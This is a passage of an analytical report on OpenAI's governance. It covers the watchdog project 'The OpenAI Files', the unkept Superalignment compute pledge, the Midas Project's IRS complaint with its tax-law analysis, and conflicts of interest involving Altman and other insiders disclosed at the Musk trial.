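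OpenAI had therefore corrected the practice a year before the site appeared, so the practice is limited evidence about the company in 2025. It still matters when judging older evidence, because former employees risked losing millions of dollars if they criticised OpenAI before May 2024. Their silence during that time does not show that they were content.

In June 2024, current and former employees described "a culture of recklessness and secrecy" to The New York Times, and the groups put the story on their home page. A disputed example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired that year after he raised security concerns with the board. OpenAI accused him of leaking a document. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #8* that the only confidential item the company identified in it was a line about planning for AGI in 2027–2028, a goal the safety team had already made public.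 Mowshowitz concluded that if Aschenbrenner's own account was true and complete, which is a big assumption, the leaking claim was at best a pretext.

### The safety commitments

OpenAI's most concrete safety promise, which Weissman had already raised with Bonta, was to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Sutskever and Leike led the team, which worked on long-term safety. Fortune (2024) reported on the leaks showing that the team never received the promised 20%.

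According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker's 2026 investigation reported that the team had received about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power. The comparison with the pledged 20% is a little rough, since the pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and its total grew quickly after that. OpenAI also had four years to deliver. It still did not keep the pledge, because it closed the team less than a year into that period.

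The groups also accused OpenAI of cutting the time and resources for safety tests so that products could launch on schedule. This accusation is harder to judge than the broken pledge because OpenAI could argue that better tools had made testing faster, and an outsider would need to know which tests it dropped.

Later testimony suggests that OpenAI did not always put launches ahead of safety. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had delayed model releases. His testimony is little evidence about the earlier events, though, because OpenAI only set up the committee in May 2024, the same month it disbanded the Superalignment team.

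A more general problem with the groups' claim that the former employees' reports "reveal a consistent pattern" is that Johnston was collecting concerns. Contented employees rarely write open letters, and a collection of complaints cannot show how many promises OpenAI kept or whether other AI companies behaved better. The agreements also discouraged complaints, which distorted the evidence in the opposite direction. The individual cases are more reliable than the pattern, and the strongest, such as the equity threat and the missing computing power, do not depend on it.

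### What the groups wanted OpenAI to change

The groups organised their proposals under three headings: responsible governance, ethical leadership and shared benefits. Across the site, the press release and Filonov's summary, the main requests were:

- keep the nonprofit in control of the business, and keep its mission ahead of other interests
- keep the limits on investors' profits, and make binding commitments to share the benefits of AI widely
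- pay more attention to safety, with oversight strong enough to hold OpenAI to its past commitments
- vet leaders for integrity and conflicts of interest, and hold them accountable
- open a new investigation into Altman's conduct

These requests aimed to reform OpenAI. Weissman wanted the state to dissolve the nonprofit, and the petitioners wanted its assets moved to other charities, but Johnston and Haworth's groups thought the company still had "a narrow window to reclaim its mission". Their approach fits their worry about AGI, since a nonprofit that has been bought out cannot stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous system. It also left them dependent on the people they had just accused of dishonesty. A new investigation, for instance, would have needed either the cooperation of Altman's board or an official with the power to demand documents.

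The request on profits was the clearest failure, since OpenAI removed the caps four months later with the agreement of both attorneys general.

### Reception and the question of funding

OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Fortune. Journalists mostly described the site without analyzing it, and generally presented it as a convenient collection of known material. Filonov agreed with much of the site's content but doubted that anything would follow, because two nonprofits could only observe. Other critics used the site as a reference. In October 2025, Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* cited its research on directors whose businesses might benefit from OpenAI's work.

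The groups stated that they had received no funding, editorial direction or support of any kind from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other OpenAI competitor. They had reason to expect questions about their backing, because a month earlier OpenAI (2025) had told Bonta that powerful detractors, many of whom would profit if it failed, "have sponsored a false narrative" about the company.

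The statement rules out competitors as funders but doesn't name the donors. Johnston later told Field that The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 in the previous year, as anyone could see from its Form 990, and joked that Musk would have to be "very thrifty" to be its backer. The small budget makes secret sponsorship by a billionaire less plausible but doesn't rule it out, and nobody has produced evidence of it. The source of funding would hardly matter for most of the site, because readers can check the published sources themselves.

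In August 2025, as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project and Johnston personally, demanding details of all their funding and their communications about OpenAI's structure. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was backing nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, but Johnston said the demands also covered "every former employee we had spoken to". After a judge questioned the breadth of OpenAI's requests in the case, Johnston avoided handing over everything, but insurers then refused to cover his organisation.

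## The complaint to the IRS and the dispute over OpenAI's tax exemption

On July 10, 2025, about three weeks after publishing The OpenAI Files, The Midas Project complained to the IRS that OpenAI's nonprofit was breaking the rules for tax-exempt charities. The California petitioners had made a similar charge to the state's attorney general in April, but the IRS, not the attorney general, decides federal tax exemption.

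### What The Midas Project alleged

In a statement on X summarising its complaint, the group accused OpenAI of dropping safeguards, tolerating widespread conflicts of interest and possibly misusing charitable funds (quoted in The Shib Daily, *OpenAI Faces IRS Heat*, 2025).

The safeguards were assurances OpenAI had given the IRS to support its exemption. It had said that the nonprofit would manage the business, that the mission would come before profit, and that OpenAI would limit conflicts of interest. The Shib Daily, a cryptocurrency project's news site, listed "relinquishing managerial control" among the safeguards, but this must be an error, since the group objected to the nonprofit relinquishing control. Some of these assurances probably come from OpenAI's annual returns, because OpenAI applied for exemption in 2016, before the capped-profit company existed.

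*OpenAI Faces IRS Scrutiny Over Sam Altman's Alleged Tax Law Violations* (Singh, 2025) reported that the allegation about insiders centred on Altman, who might receive equity worth billions of dollars in the restructuring. The group also pointed to stakes that Altman and other directors held in companies that did business with OpenAI.

The Midas Project alleged that the nonprofit's grants often came "in the form of API credits that effectively subsidize demand for the for-profit". An API credit is prepaid use of OpenAI's models through a customer's own software. A school that builds its systems on free credits may have to start paying when they run out.

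Both headlines overstated the story. OpenAI faced a complaint, which anyone can send, and the IRS had not said it would investigate.

### Private inurement and private benefit

A charity must operate "exclusively" for charitable purposes, but courts do not read the word literally. The Supreme Court explained in *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945) that a charity may have minor non-charitable purposes but loses its exemption if it has a single substantial one, however much good it does.

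The ban on private inurement applies to insiders, meaning people such as directors, officers and founders who can influence the charity. Even a small amount of inurement violates it. A fair salary is not inurement, because the charity gets work of equal value in return.

The limit on private benefit applies to everyone else too, but it allows incidental gains. A charity that cleans up a lake raises the value of nearby houses without jeopardizing its exemption. The usual questions are whether the charity could have done its work without the private gain, and how large that gain is compared with the public benefit.

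The San Francisco Foundation and the other petitioners treated these rules as one. They argued that billions of dollars in gains for Microsoft and other investors amounted to inurement, and cited *Harding Hospital v. United States* (1974). In that case, a contract gave a group of doctors control over a nonprofit hospital's patients and the income from them, plus reduced rent.

Microsoft is harder to treat as an insider. In *United Cancer Council v. Commissioner* (1999), a federal appeals court found that a professional fundraiser was an outsider with whom the charity had made a bad bargain, even though the charity received less than a tenth of the money raised. If OpenAI negotiated with Microsoft at arm's length, as its lawyers maintained, Microsoft's profits should be judged under the private benefit rule.

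The petitioners had a better case there. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company needed outside capital to buy computing power and had to offer staff a share in its success to recruit them. Those needs made some private gain unavoidable, but they did not make it small. Investors and employees stood to receive tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and the petitioners called them the "ultimate beneficiaries" of OpenAI's work. The lawyers would presumably reply that safe AGI would benefit humanity even more. Nobody can measure that benefit, so a court would have trouble weighing it against the private gain.

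In practice, courts have a more manageable test for charities that go into business with investors. They ask who is in charge.

### Control of a joint enterprise

The petitioners relied on two hospital cases. In *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner* (1999), a nonprofit's only activity was holding a share of a partnership that ran a surgery centre in California. The nonprofit chose half of the managers, while an affiliate of its for-profit partner ran the centre day to day under a long contract. The Tax Court found that private parties effectively controlled the business and denied the nonprofit a tax exemption. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2001.

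In *St. David's Health Care System v. United States* (2003), a Texas charity had put its hospitals into a partnership with a for-profit chain. The trial judge thought the charity clearly deserved its tax exemption. The appeals court disagreed and ordered a trial on whether the charity had kept control of the partnership. St. David's could appoint half of the partnership's board and had several other formal powers, but the judges doubted that it could use them against a partner that managed the hospitals. A jury later decided in the charity's favour.

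On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit was in a much stronger position than either of these charities, since its own board governed the capped-profit company.

The courts in both cases also considered effective control, so the failed dismissal of Altman matters more in tax law than under the nonprofit's charter. But the judges examined permanent arrangements, such as management contracts and the right to appoint directors, rather than a single confrontation. An investigator would want to read Microsoft's contracts and the company's operating agreement, which are private, to see whether investors could block the board's decisions.

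OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the tax claim had "no legal grounding." They argued that a charity can pursue its mission through a business that makes money for other people, as long as it keeps control of both. They did not discuss *Redlands* or *St. David's* by name, but they defended OpenAI on the same ground.

The lawyers' example, Mozilla, supports only part of their argument. The Mozilla Foundation owns all of the company that makes Firefox. The lawyers mentioned that the company had worked with Google and Yahoo, but those were search deals, and neither firm bought a share of Mozilla. The example shows that a charity can own a profitable business, which the petitioners had not denied. It has little bearing on a charity that lets investors take most of the profits.

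Tax scholars largely agree that a charity can pursue profit so long as its charitable goal takes precedence, as Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, told Fortune (2024). Jill Horwitz has similarly argued that when the charitable and commercial sides of a venture conflict, the charitable side must prevail. Jones thought OpenAI's structure could be acceptable, but Horwitz was one of the scholars who doubted that the board was really in charge. By late 2024, some other specialists thought OpenAI had reached or passed the limits of what the structure allowed.

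#### How the PBC changed the test

The restructuring that The Midas Project objected to may have made OpenAI's tax position safer. OpenAI had described its main operating companies as partnerships in its tax returns. The IRS generally treats a partnership's business as the business of its partners, so a charity in a partnership has to show that it controls what the partnership does. A corporation, however, is a separate taxpayer, so a charity can hold shares in one, as many endowments do, without the IRS treating the corporation's business as the charity's own.

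The nonprofit gave up direct management of the business, as The Midas Project feared, but it needed that control less for tax purposes because OpenAI Group PBC is a corporation. Running a corporate subsidiary too closely can even create a problem for a charity, because the IRS may then treat the two as a single entity.

Advocates for the charity's mission and advisers who want to protect its exemption can want opposite things. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, found that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, and objected that they would favour investors. A tax adviser might also worry that they ran both organisations and could not show which one they were acting for at a given moment.

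The nonprofit still chooses the company's directors through a special Class N share, and would keep this power even if it sold its whole 26% stake, according to a critical commentary in Fortune (2026). OpenAI can therefore still claim the formal control that its lawyers relied on in May 2025.

The PBC structure does not settle whether the nonprofit received a fair price. If the nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps was worth more than the shares and warrant it received in exchange, investors got the difference, which would be a private benefit. If directors or officers held equity whose caps were removed, their share of that benefit could also be inurement. The Midas Project complained before OpenAI had settled these terms, but the exchange is now probably the most important transaction for the IRS to examine. The IRS would need the valuations behind the deal and a list of the insiders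 who gained from it.

### Taxes on excess benefits

Until 1996, the IRS had few options between ignoring an insider's excessive gains and revoking the charity's exemption. Revocation often punished the wrong party, since the charity had already lost money to the insider. Congress therefore created taxes that the insider must pay personally.

They apply when someone with substantial influence over a charity receives more from it than they give in return. Suppose a director receives shares worth $150 million for work worth $50 million. The excess benefit is $100 million, with these consequences:

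- The director owes a tax of 25%, or $25 million.
- The director must also return the $100 million to the charity, with interest.
- If the director misses the deadline for repaying it, the IRS can add a tax of 200%, or $200 million.

A director who gained $100 million from the deal and repaid it on time would end up $25 million worse off, apart from interest, than if the deal had never happened. A director who kept the money would owe $225 million in tax. The other directors who knowingly approved the deal would owe at most $20,000 between them.

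A charity can protect its insiders by having directors with no stake in a deal approve it, use data on comparable deals and record their reasons at the time. The IRS must then presume that the price was fair unless it finds evidence to the contrary. The comparison can include pay at for-profit companies, which matters for a charity that controls one of the most valuable start-ups in the world.

#### Altman and the other insiders

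OpenAI usually answers claims about Altman's personal gain by saying that he holds no equity in the company. That is a good answer to an accusation of excess benefit through equity, because the taxes on excess benefits apply to what an insider has received, and in July 2025 the award that The Midas Project described was only a possibility. Even a very large grant of shares would be lawful if Altman's total pay were reasonable for the work.

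The allegations about outside investments require more evidence. If OpenAI bought electricity from a company in which Altman had invested, his stake would create a conflict of interest, but an excess benefit would arise only if OpenAI overpaid. The tax rules also generally treat a company as an insider only if insiders hold more than 35% of it. To apply these rules, the IRS would need the price OpenAI paid, the market price at the time, each insider's stake and the names of the people who approved the deal.

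In a May 2026 letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited reports that the new board had set up an audit committee after his return to review such conflicts. The House committee wrote that OpenAI had not disclosed the details. Those details would show whether OpenAI followed the procedure that earns a presumption of fairness.

In its 2024 return, OpenAI denied providing any excess benefit that year or leaving any from earlier years unreported. It also denied any business transaction with directors, officers, founders or companies in which they held more than 35%. But the form's questions concern the nonprofit's own dealings, and the nonprofit did little business, reporting one employee and $14,076 in pay for the year. The Midas Project was worried about deals with the operating companies, so OpenAI could answer truthfully without addressing the allegations.

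Another answer in the same return may limit the IRS's reach. OpenAI reported that the nonprofit had no "controlled entity" as defined in section 512(b)(13) of the tax code. That answer can be consistent with OpenAI's assurances to Bonta that the nonprofit controlled everything, because its lawyers were writing about the power to make decisions. For a partnership, section 512(b)(13) defines control as owning more than half of the profits or capital.

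The excess-benefit rules use a similar definition to decide when a payment by a subsidiary counts as a payment by its parent charity. If the nonprofit did not own enough of the capped-profit company, an insider who received too much from the company might argue that the nonprofit had not provided the benefit. The IRS could answer that the nonprofit provided it indirectly, because the nonprofit's board governed the company. The nonprofit may find it harder to avoid the definition now, because control of a corporation can depend on votes and the nonprofit elects the PBC's directors.

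OpenAI's lawyers argued that letting employees share in the company's success was necessary to attract talent. That should be enough to justify equity for ordinary researchers, who have no influence over the nonprofit, but it is less clearly enough for founders and officers. One co-founder disclosed a stake worth nearly $30 billion in 2026, according to a news headline that the House Oversight Committee cited. The test for an excess benefit uses the stake's value when the person received it, and a share in an unproven laboratory might have been worth little then, so the stake's present value does not prove an excess benefit. The IRS would have to know when OpenAI granted the equity and what the co-founder gave for it.

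The IRS may have run out of time to charge excess-benefit taxes on the oldest transactions. It normally has three years from the filing of a charity's return, or six if the charity did not disclose the transaction. If OpenAI filed its 2019 return in November 2020, on the same schedule as its recent ones, the six-year period ended in November 2026, and the IRS probably can no longer tax the creation of the capped-profit company.

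### Grants in the form of credits

The allegation about credits is simple to state, but its importance depends on who paid for them.

If the company gave free credits directly to a school, the nonprofit lost nothing, and the gift was ordinary corporate giving made in the usual hope of winning a customer. If the company donated credits to the nonprofit, which passed them on, the nonprofit spent no money but lent its name to the company's marketing. The serious possibility is that the nonprofit bought credits from the company with its own cash. Donated money would then have become the company's revenue, in which investors had a large share.

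OpenAI's nonprofit probably did not fund most of its 2024 grants by passing on donated credits. On its tax return for that year, it reported giving $7.6 million in grants, up from $2.6 million in 2023, but receiving only $4,433 in contributions and no more than $25,000 in non-cash gifts. Its total assets fell from $22.7 million to $14.7 million, about as much as one would expect if it had paid for the grants itself. Charities leave donated services out of these figures, and OpenAI might have treated credits as a service, but then the credits should not have appeared among the grants either.

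The nonprofit either gave cash or bought credits to give away. OpenAI said the 2024 grants supported "economic empowerment" and research on AI alignment and safety, and some of that work would have needed money for salaries. An examiner could determine which form the grants took by comparing the company's sales to the nonprofit with the grant list in Schedule I, which has separate columns for cash and non-cash help.

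A May 2025 letter to Bonta from OpenAI's lawyers gives some support to The Midas Project's argument. The lawyers wrote that OpenAI had committed $50 million in "research grants, compute funding, and API access" to a group of research institutions, and they presented this as a model for the work that the restructuring would expand. OpenAI therefore combines money and access to its products when it describes its giving. The letter does not show that the nonprofit paid, because the lawyers used "OpenAI" to mean the whole enterprise.

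The closest precedent in the April petition is *est of Hawaii v. Commissioner* (1979), about a nonprofit that taught a self-improvement course under licence from for-profit companies. The Tax Court denied it an exemption because it was "simply the instrument to subsidize the for-profit corporations". A charity that mainly bought its own subsidiary's product and gave it away would resemble that nonprofit.

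Whether the grants were mainly purchased credits matters because grants made up 98% of the nonprofit's spending in 2024, even though the sums were trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If most of the grants were credits, serving the company would have been a substantial part of what the charity did that year. If only a few were, the benefit to the company would probably count as incidental, particularly where a safety researcher needed access to OpenAI's models to study them.

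The nonprofit's giving has since grown. In December 2025 it awarded $40.5 million to more than 200 nonprofits, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported that the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars. At this scale, even a modest share given as credits would be worth investigating. Cash grants can also return to the company if recipients spend them on ChatGPT, but that would be a real tax problem only if the nonprofit required or expected it.

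### What the IRS could do

Revoking the nonprofit's tax exemption would be a strange remedy for the harm that The Midas Project described, because the people the charity is supposed to help would bear the cost. Any insiders who had benefited improperly would keep their gains unless the IRS taxed them separately. At the end of 2025, the nonprofit held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI stock and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It probably paid very little for the stock, so if it lost its exemption and then sold the stock at that value, federal corporate tax at 21% could take about $29 billion.

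The IRS's rules also weigh against revocation. When the agency finds an excess benefit, it considers how large the benefit was compared with the charity's legitimate work, whether it happened repeatedly, whether the charity has corrected it and whether the charity has introduced safeguards. A foundation that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars will do better on these factors than the nonprofit did in 2024, when it spent less than $8 million.

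The IRS could also leave the exemption in place but reclassify the nonprofit. Federal law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. After the restructuring, some commentators speculated that the newly renamed OpenAI Foundation had become a private foundation. Ellen Aprill, a tax scholar at UCLA's law school, disagreed. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, she explains why the foundation still qualifies as a public charity and what would follow if it did not.

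As a private foundation, the nonprofit would own too much of the company, because a private foundation and its insiders may generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock between them. Almost any deal with an insider would be illegal, even at a fair price. The nonprofit would also have to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year. On $167 billion, that could mean more than $8 billion, compared with the $41 million it gave in 2025. Aprill concludes that the nonprofit keeps the more favourable status, and her critical writing about OpenAI's governance makes that conclusion harder to dismiss as partisan.

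### Tax secrecy and the fate of the complaint

People usually send complaints about charities on Form 13909, with any supporting documents. Section 6103's confidentiality rule covers even whether the IRS is examining a taxpayer, so The Midas Project cannot find out whether anyone opened its complaint.

Congress has only limited access to tax return information. The chairs of its tax committees can request it, but the House Oversight Committee, which wrote to Altman about his conflicts of interest, is not a tax committee. Its inquiry could produce evidence of interest to the IRS, but it was not a tax investigation.

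The secrecy has exceptions. The IRS publishes the names of charities whose exemption it revokes, because donors need to know whether their gifts are deductible. A dispute also becomes public if a charity or an insider fights the agency in court. OpenAI would have to use its annual return to report any excess benefit it discovered. But if the IRS examined OpenAI and found nothing, or an insider quietly paid a tax, the public might never know.

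Jones made the easy mistake of inferring from a lack of public news that regulators were not examining OpenAI. He told Fortune in November 2024 that OpenAI's commitment to its mission was probably one reason the public had not heard of a challenge from the IRS or an attorney general. But Delaware's attorney general had opened her review six weeks earlier, and California's investigation had probably begun that spring.

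Political officials cannot lawfully push the complaint forward or stop it. Senators noted in a September 2026 letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), that section 7217 of the tax code bars senior executive branch officials from asking the IRS to start or end an audit of a particular taxpayer. They were responding to a New York Post report that Treasury officials were preparing to revoke the exemptions of left-leaning groups before the midterm elections. The groups they named included the Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center, but not OpenAI. If the report was accurate, even a well-supported IRS case against a prominent charity would now raise suspicions about its motive.

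By early December 2026, 17 months after the complaint, neither the IRS nor OpenAI had announced an examination, a penalty or a change in the nonprofit's status. The nonprofit had filed its 2025 return as a tax-exempt charity and was now the largest in the United States by assets.

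## The conflict-of-interest allegations and what later disclosures showed

The Midas Project could not find out how the IRS assessed its claims about OpenAI's insiders. Ten months after its complaint, however, the trial of Musk's lawsuit made some of those insiders' investments public. The watchdogs were right about Altman's main holdings but had missed some large interests held by other people.

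It is much harder to say whether anyone misused a position at OpenAI. An executive who stands to gain from one of the company's decisions has a conflict of interest, even without taking part in the decision. To show that the conflict did harm, a critic would also need evidence that the executive influenced the decision and that OpenAI got worse terms as a result.

### What the watchdogs could find in 2025

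The OpenAI Files listed companies that Altman had invested in and that also had business with OpenAI. The Verge gave six examples: Retro Biosciences, Helion Energy, Reddit, Stripe, Rewind AI and Rain AI. The two groups counted possible acquisitions as business, along with partnerships and supply contracts, so a company could be listed without ever having sold OpenAI anything.

The watchdogs' evidence was strongest for Reddit, the discussion site. Altman's stake appeared in securities filings and was worth more than $600 million on the day Reddit went public in 2024. That May, OpenAI announced that it would pay to use Reddit's content, and the news sent Reddit's shares up 13%, according to Quartz. Public information therefore showed that Altman had gained from an OpenAI deal, but not whether he had helped negotiate it.

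The Wall Street Journal's 2024 investigation, *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rich*, reported that Altman chaired Helion, which is trying to build the first fusion power plant, and had put $375 million into it in 2021, his largest investment in any start-up. OpenAI was negotiating to buy vast quantities of electricity from Helion for its data centres. The Journal also reported that Altman had recused himself from the talks because of his interest in Helion.

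The public knew less about Altman's other two large holdings. He was an early investor in Stripe, which processes payments for OpenAI, but Stripe is private and the size of his stake was not public. He said he had put $180 million into Retro, an anti-ageing company that worked with OpenAI on a model for designing proteins, but the later value of that stake was not known.

The groups also had concerns about three other directors:

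- Bret Taylor, the board's chair, runs Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents and uses OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe app gives users access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi runs Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm owned by BlackRock that has money in data centres.

These jobs were public knowledge, so nobody could dispute that the interests existed. Taylor and D'Angelo each ran a business that would benefit if OpenAI charged its customers less, and as directors they could learn about OpenAI's plans before other customers did. The concern about Ogunlesi was more general, since almost any investor in data centres gains when OpenAI needs more of them. The groups had no evidence in any of the three cases that a director had influenced a particular contract.

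### The list shown in court

On May 12, 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gave the main values as of the end of 2025: $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in Stripe, $258 million in Retro and $3.2 million in the chip maker Cerebras. These four stakes total about $2.6 billion, two thirds of it in Helion. Altman had sold his Reddit shares by then.

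The other companies on the list were Lattice, which makes software for managing staff; Humane, a device maker; Software Applications, a software maker; and Formation Bio, a pharmaceutical company. The most important item was Altman's stake in Helion. Under cross-examination, he agreed that he owned about a third of the company, GeekWire reported.

Four of the six companies that The Verge named were on the court's list, including the three in which Altman still had large stakes. Rewind AI and Rain AI were not on it. Their absence doesn't prove the groups wrong, because the groups had included possible deals, while the list covered companies that had already done business with OpenAI.

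The Midas Project had warned the IRS about a grant of OpenAI shares to Altman. Seven months after the restructuring closed, he had not received one and still held no direct equity in the company.

The trial did not decide whether any of these investments had led to wrongdoing. On May 18, a nine-member advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims without ruling on their merits (Fortune, 2026). Musk then promised to appeal (The Ringer, 2026).

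### What a deal could be worth to Altman

The $2 billion total that made headlines is a poor measure of the conflict. Altman's incentive is better measured by multiplying the value of his stake in a company by the percentage rise that a deal might cause. Stripe handles payments for so many businesses that it would be worth about as much without OpenAI. Helion has no revenue, so a large customer or investor could greatly increase its value.

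In a May 8 letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that he had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation, which Reuters put at $5.4 billion. The table compares this rise with those for the other stakes. The rises for Helion and Reddit come from press reports, and those for Stripe and Cerebras are only illustrations.

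| Company | Altman's stake | Rise in the company's value | Altman's gain on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | $1.65 billion | 548% (proposed investment) | about $9 billion |
| Reddit | $600 million | 13% (news of the content deal) | about $78 million |
| Stripe | $633 million | 1% (illustration) | about $6 million |
| Cerebras | $3.2 million | 100% (illustration) | $3.2 million |

The Helion figure is probably a little too high, because the $35 billion may have included the new investors' money. Altman also could not have sold a third of a private company at that price. Even so, an OpenAI investment of $500 million could have added several billion dollars to his net worth on paper.

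The proposal also set Altman's interests against OpenAI's. At a $35 billion valuation, $500 million would have bought OpenAI about 1.4% of Helion. OpenAI would have wanted a low valuation, to get more shares for its money, while Altman would have gained from a high one. He reportedly wanted OpenAI to lead the funding round, and the lead investor usually negotiates the price the other investors pay.

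The $35 billion figure was not necessarily too high, and Helion could be worth far more if its technology works. But valuing a company that has never sold electricity takes a lot of judgment, and OpenAI needed that judgment to come from people with nothing to gain from the answer. According to the press report cited in the House letter, some employees were "unnerved" by the proposal and stayed out of a Slack channel set up to discuss it because they worried that their comments might end up in court. If that is right, the conflict was already making it harder for OpenAI to get honest advice from its staff.

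### What Altman's recusals covered

OpenAI says that it has a process for handling these conflicts and that Altman follows it. Taylor said in 2024 that Altman had "consistently followed policies". Without seeing those policies, or knowing how the audit committee set up after Altman's return applies them, outsiders cannot tell whether following them would have protected OpenAI.

Altman gave the fullest public account of the process when Molo asked him what he meant by recusing himself from dealings with Helion. He said the recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Under this narrow definition, an executive could suggest a deal, argue for it and perhaps help negotiate it, as long as somebody else made the final decision.

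Altman's part in the Helion dealings fits that definition. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. When the two companies signed an agreement in 2024, he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign. The agreement gave OpenAI an opportunity to buy power later, and OpenAI had not received any by the time of the trial. Altman knew that the companies had made a second agreement in March 2026 but said he was not familiar with its details.

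The 2024 report that Altman had recused himself from the talks was accurate, but it did not mention that he had proposed the relationship with Helion. His early advocacy was not necessarily improper. The directors presumably knew that he chaired Helion, and a company that needs enormous amounts of electricity has good reason to listen to a chief executive who knows the energy business. But they should have given his endorsement less weight and found someone else to assess the deal.

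The boundary was also difficult to maintain in practice. Altman acknowledged that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, while also chairing Helion, which wanted to sell energy. He left Helion's board in March 2026, which Helion said would let the two companies explore future partnerships. Leaving ended his duty as a director to look after Helion's interests, but he kept his one-third stake in the company, which is a much bigger reason to want a generous deal.

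Altman's involvement is clearest in the Reddit deal. Molo accused him of leading the negotiations for the 2024 content deal, which GeekWire put at $200 million. Altman replied that the deal came out of mediation after a threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context. He said other people were in the room and the board would approve any final terms, and he called this a "standard corporate recusal".

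Most people would not call it a recusal, because he helped negotiate with a company in which he had a very large stake. The arrangement he described is closer to another accepted safeguard, in which directors with no interest in a deal learn about the conflict and then decide whether to approve the terms. That can work well if they have full information and are prepared to say no. The negotiator still has a lot of influence, since the board sees only the offer he brings back.

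The trial coverage does not show that OpenAI paid Reddit too much. To find out, an investigator would compare the price with what other AI companies paid for the same content, and check what the directors knew about Altman's stake when they approved the deal.

Before November 2023, the safeguards seem to have been weaker. Directors at the time were uneasy about how little they knew of Altman's start-up investments, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). Some who voted to remove him felt they could not judge his conflicts without proper disclosure. This is a more basic failure than a narrow definition of recusal, because a board cannot ask an executive to step aside over an interest it doesn't know about.

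The House committee wrote that the board had asked Altman to step down because of these gaps in its knowledge. Business Today's account supports only the weaker claim that the gaps were among the directors' worries.

The audit committee may have solved the disclosure problem, but it evidently did not stop Altman from proposing deals. One example was the Helion investment, made more than two years after the committee was created. Another involved Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which he has invested through his family office. GeekWire, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that he approached the company in the summer of 2025 about working with OpenAI on data centres in space.

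### Brockman, Cerebras and the other directors

The watchdogs had concentrated on Altman and the directors and paid little attention to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. In May 2026, Brockman disclosed a stake of nearly $30 billion, which would be about 3.5% of the company at the valuation of about $850 billion that the press was reporting for its planned stock market listing. He had therefore benefited much more directly from OpenAI's growth than Altman had.

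Brockman's stake gave him a strong personal interest in how the restructuring treated existing shareholders, though it is not in itself evidence of misconduct. He already held equity worth a fortune when the critics warned in 2024 and 2025 about equity that Altman might receive.

The trial also revealed that Brockman had stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and owned a percentage of Altman's family fund. These interests matter when Altman recuses himself from a deal, because Brockman, as OpenAI's president, is an obvious candidate to take over. If the deal would raise the value of Altman's investments, Brockman might gain from it too. OpenAI would need to exclude both of them, and it could do so only if it knew about their financial ties to each other.

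According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Brockman also held shares in Cerebras, as did Altman and D'Angelo. OpenAI signed a computing contract with Cerebras about two months after the restructuring agreements of October 2025. The watchdogs published *The OpenAI Files* before this contract existed, so they could not have included it. *OpenAI Report Card* puts the contract's value at $20 billion, while Reuters puts it at $10 billion, perhaps because they were counting different stages of the agreement.

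Cerebras was a minor conflict for Altman. His $3.2 million stake was about 0.2% of the value of his Helion stake, although the year-end figure may not reflect any increase that the contract caused. The contract matters more as a test of the board. Because the chief executive, the president and a director all held shares in Cerebras, OpenAI needed other people to choose the supplier and approve the price. It had enough other directors to do this but has not said who made the decision. The size of the contract alone does not prove that these shareholdings influenced it, since OpenAI was buying computing power from almost anyone who could supply it.

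D'Angelo's case shows how limited the public sources were. The groups had pointed to Quora because it was public knowledge that he ran it. His Cerebras shares were a private investment, tied to a much larger transaction than anything Quora was likely to do with OpenAI.

As for Taylor, *OpenAI Report Card* lists Sierra as an OpenAI "Frontier Partner", which confirms that the two companies have a formal business relationship. The listing does not show that Sierra received better terms than other partners or that Taylor had any part in choosing it. Later disclosures have added even less support for the allegation about Ogunlesi. His firm still has an obvious interest in the growth of data centres, but nobody has linked that interest to a decision he made at OpenAI.

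Some critics now describe these deals as a pattern of self-dealing. The description is fair in the sense that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly had financial interests on both sides of a transaction. But the evidence does not show that they enriched themselves at OpenAI's expense, because nobody outside the company has compared the terms with what OpenAI could have got elsewhere.

### The House inquiry

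James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, signed the letter to Altman on May 8, 2026, during the trial. The committee was investigating whether executives used money from nonprofits to inflate the value of start-ups in which they had a personal interest. It said the results would inform possible legislation on audits and conflicts of interest.

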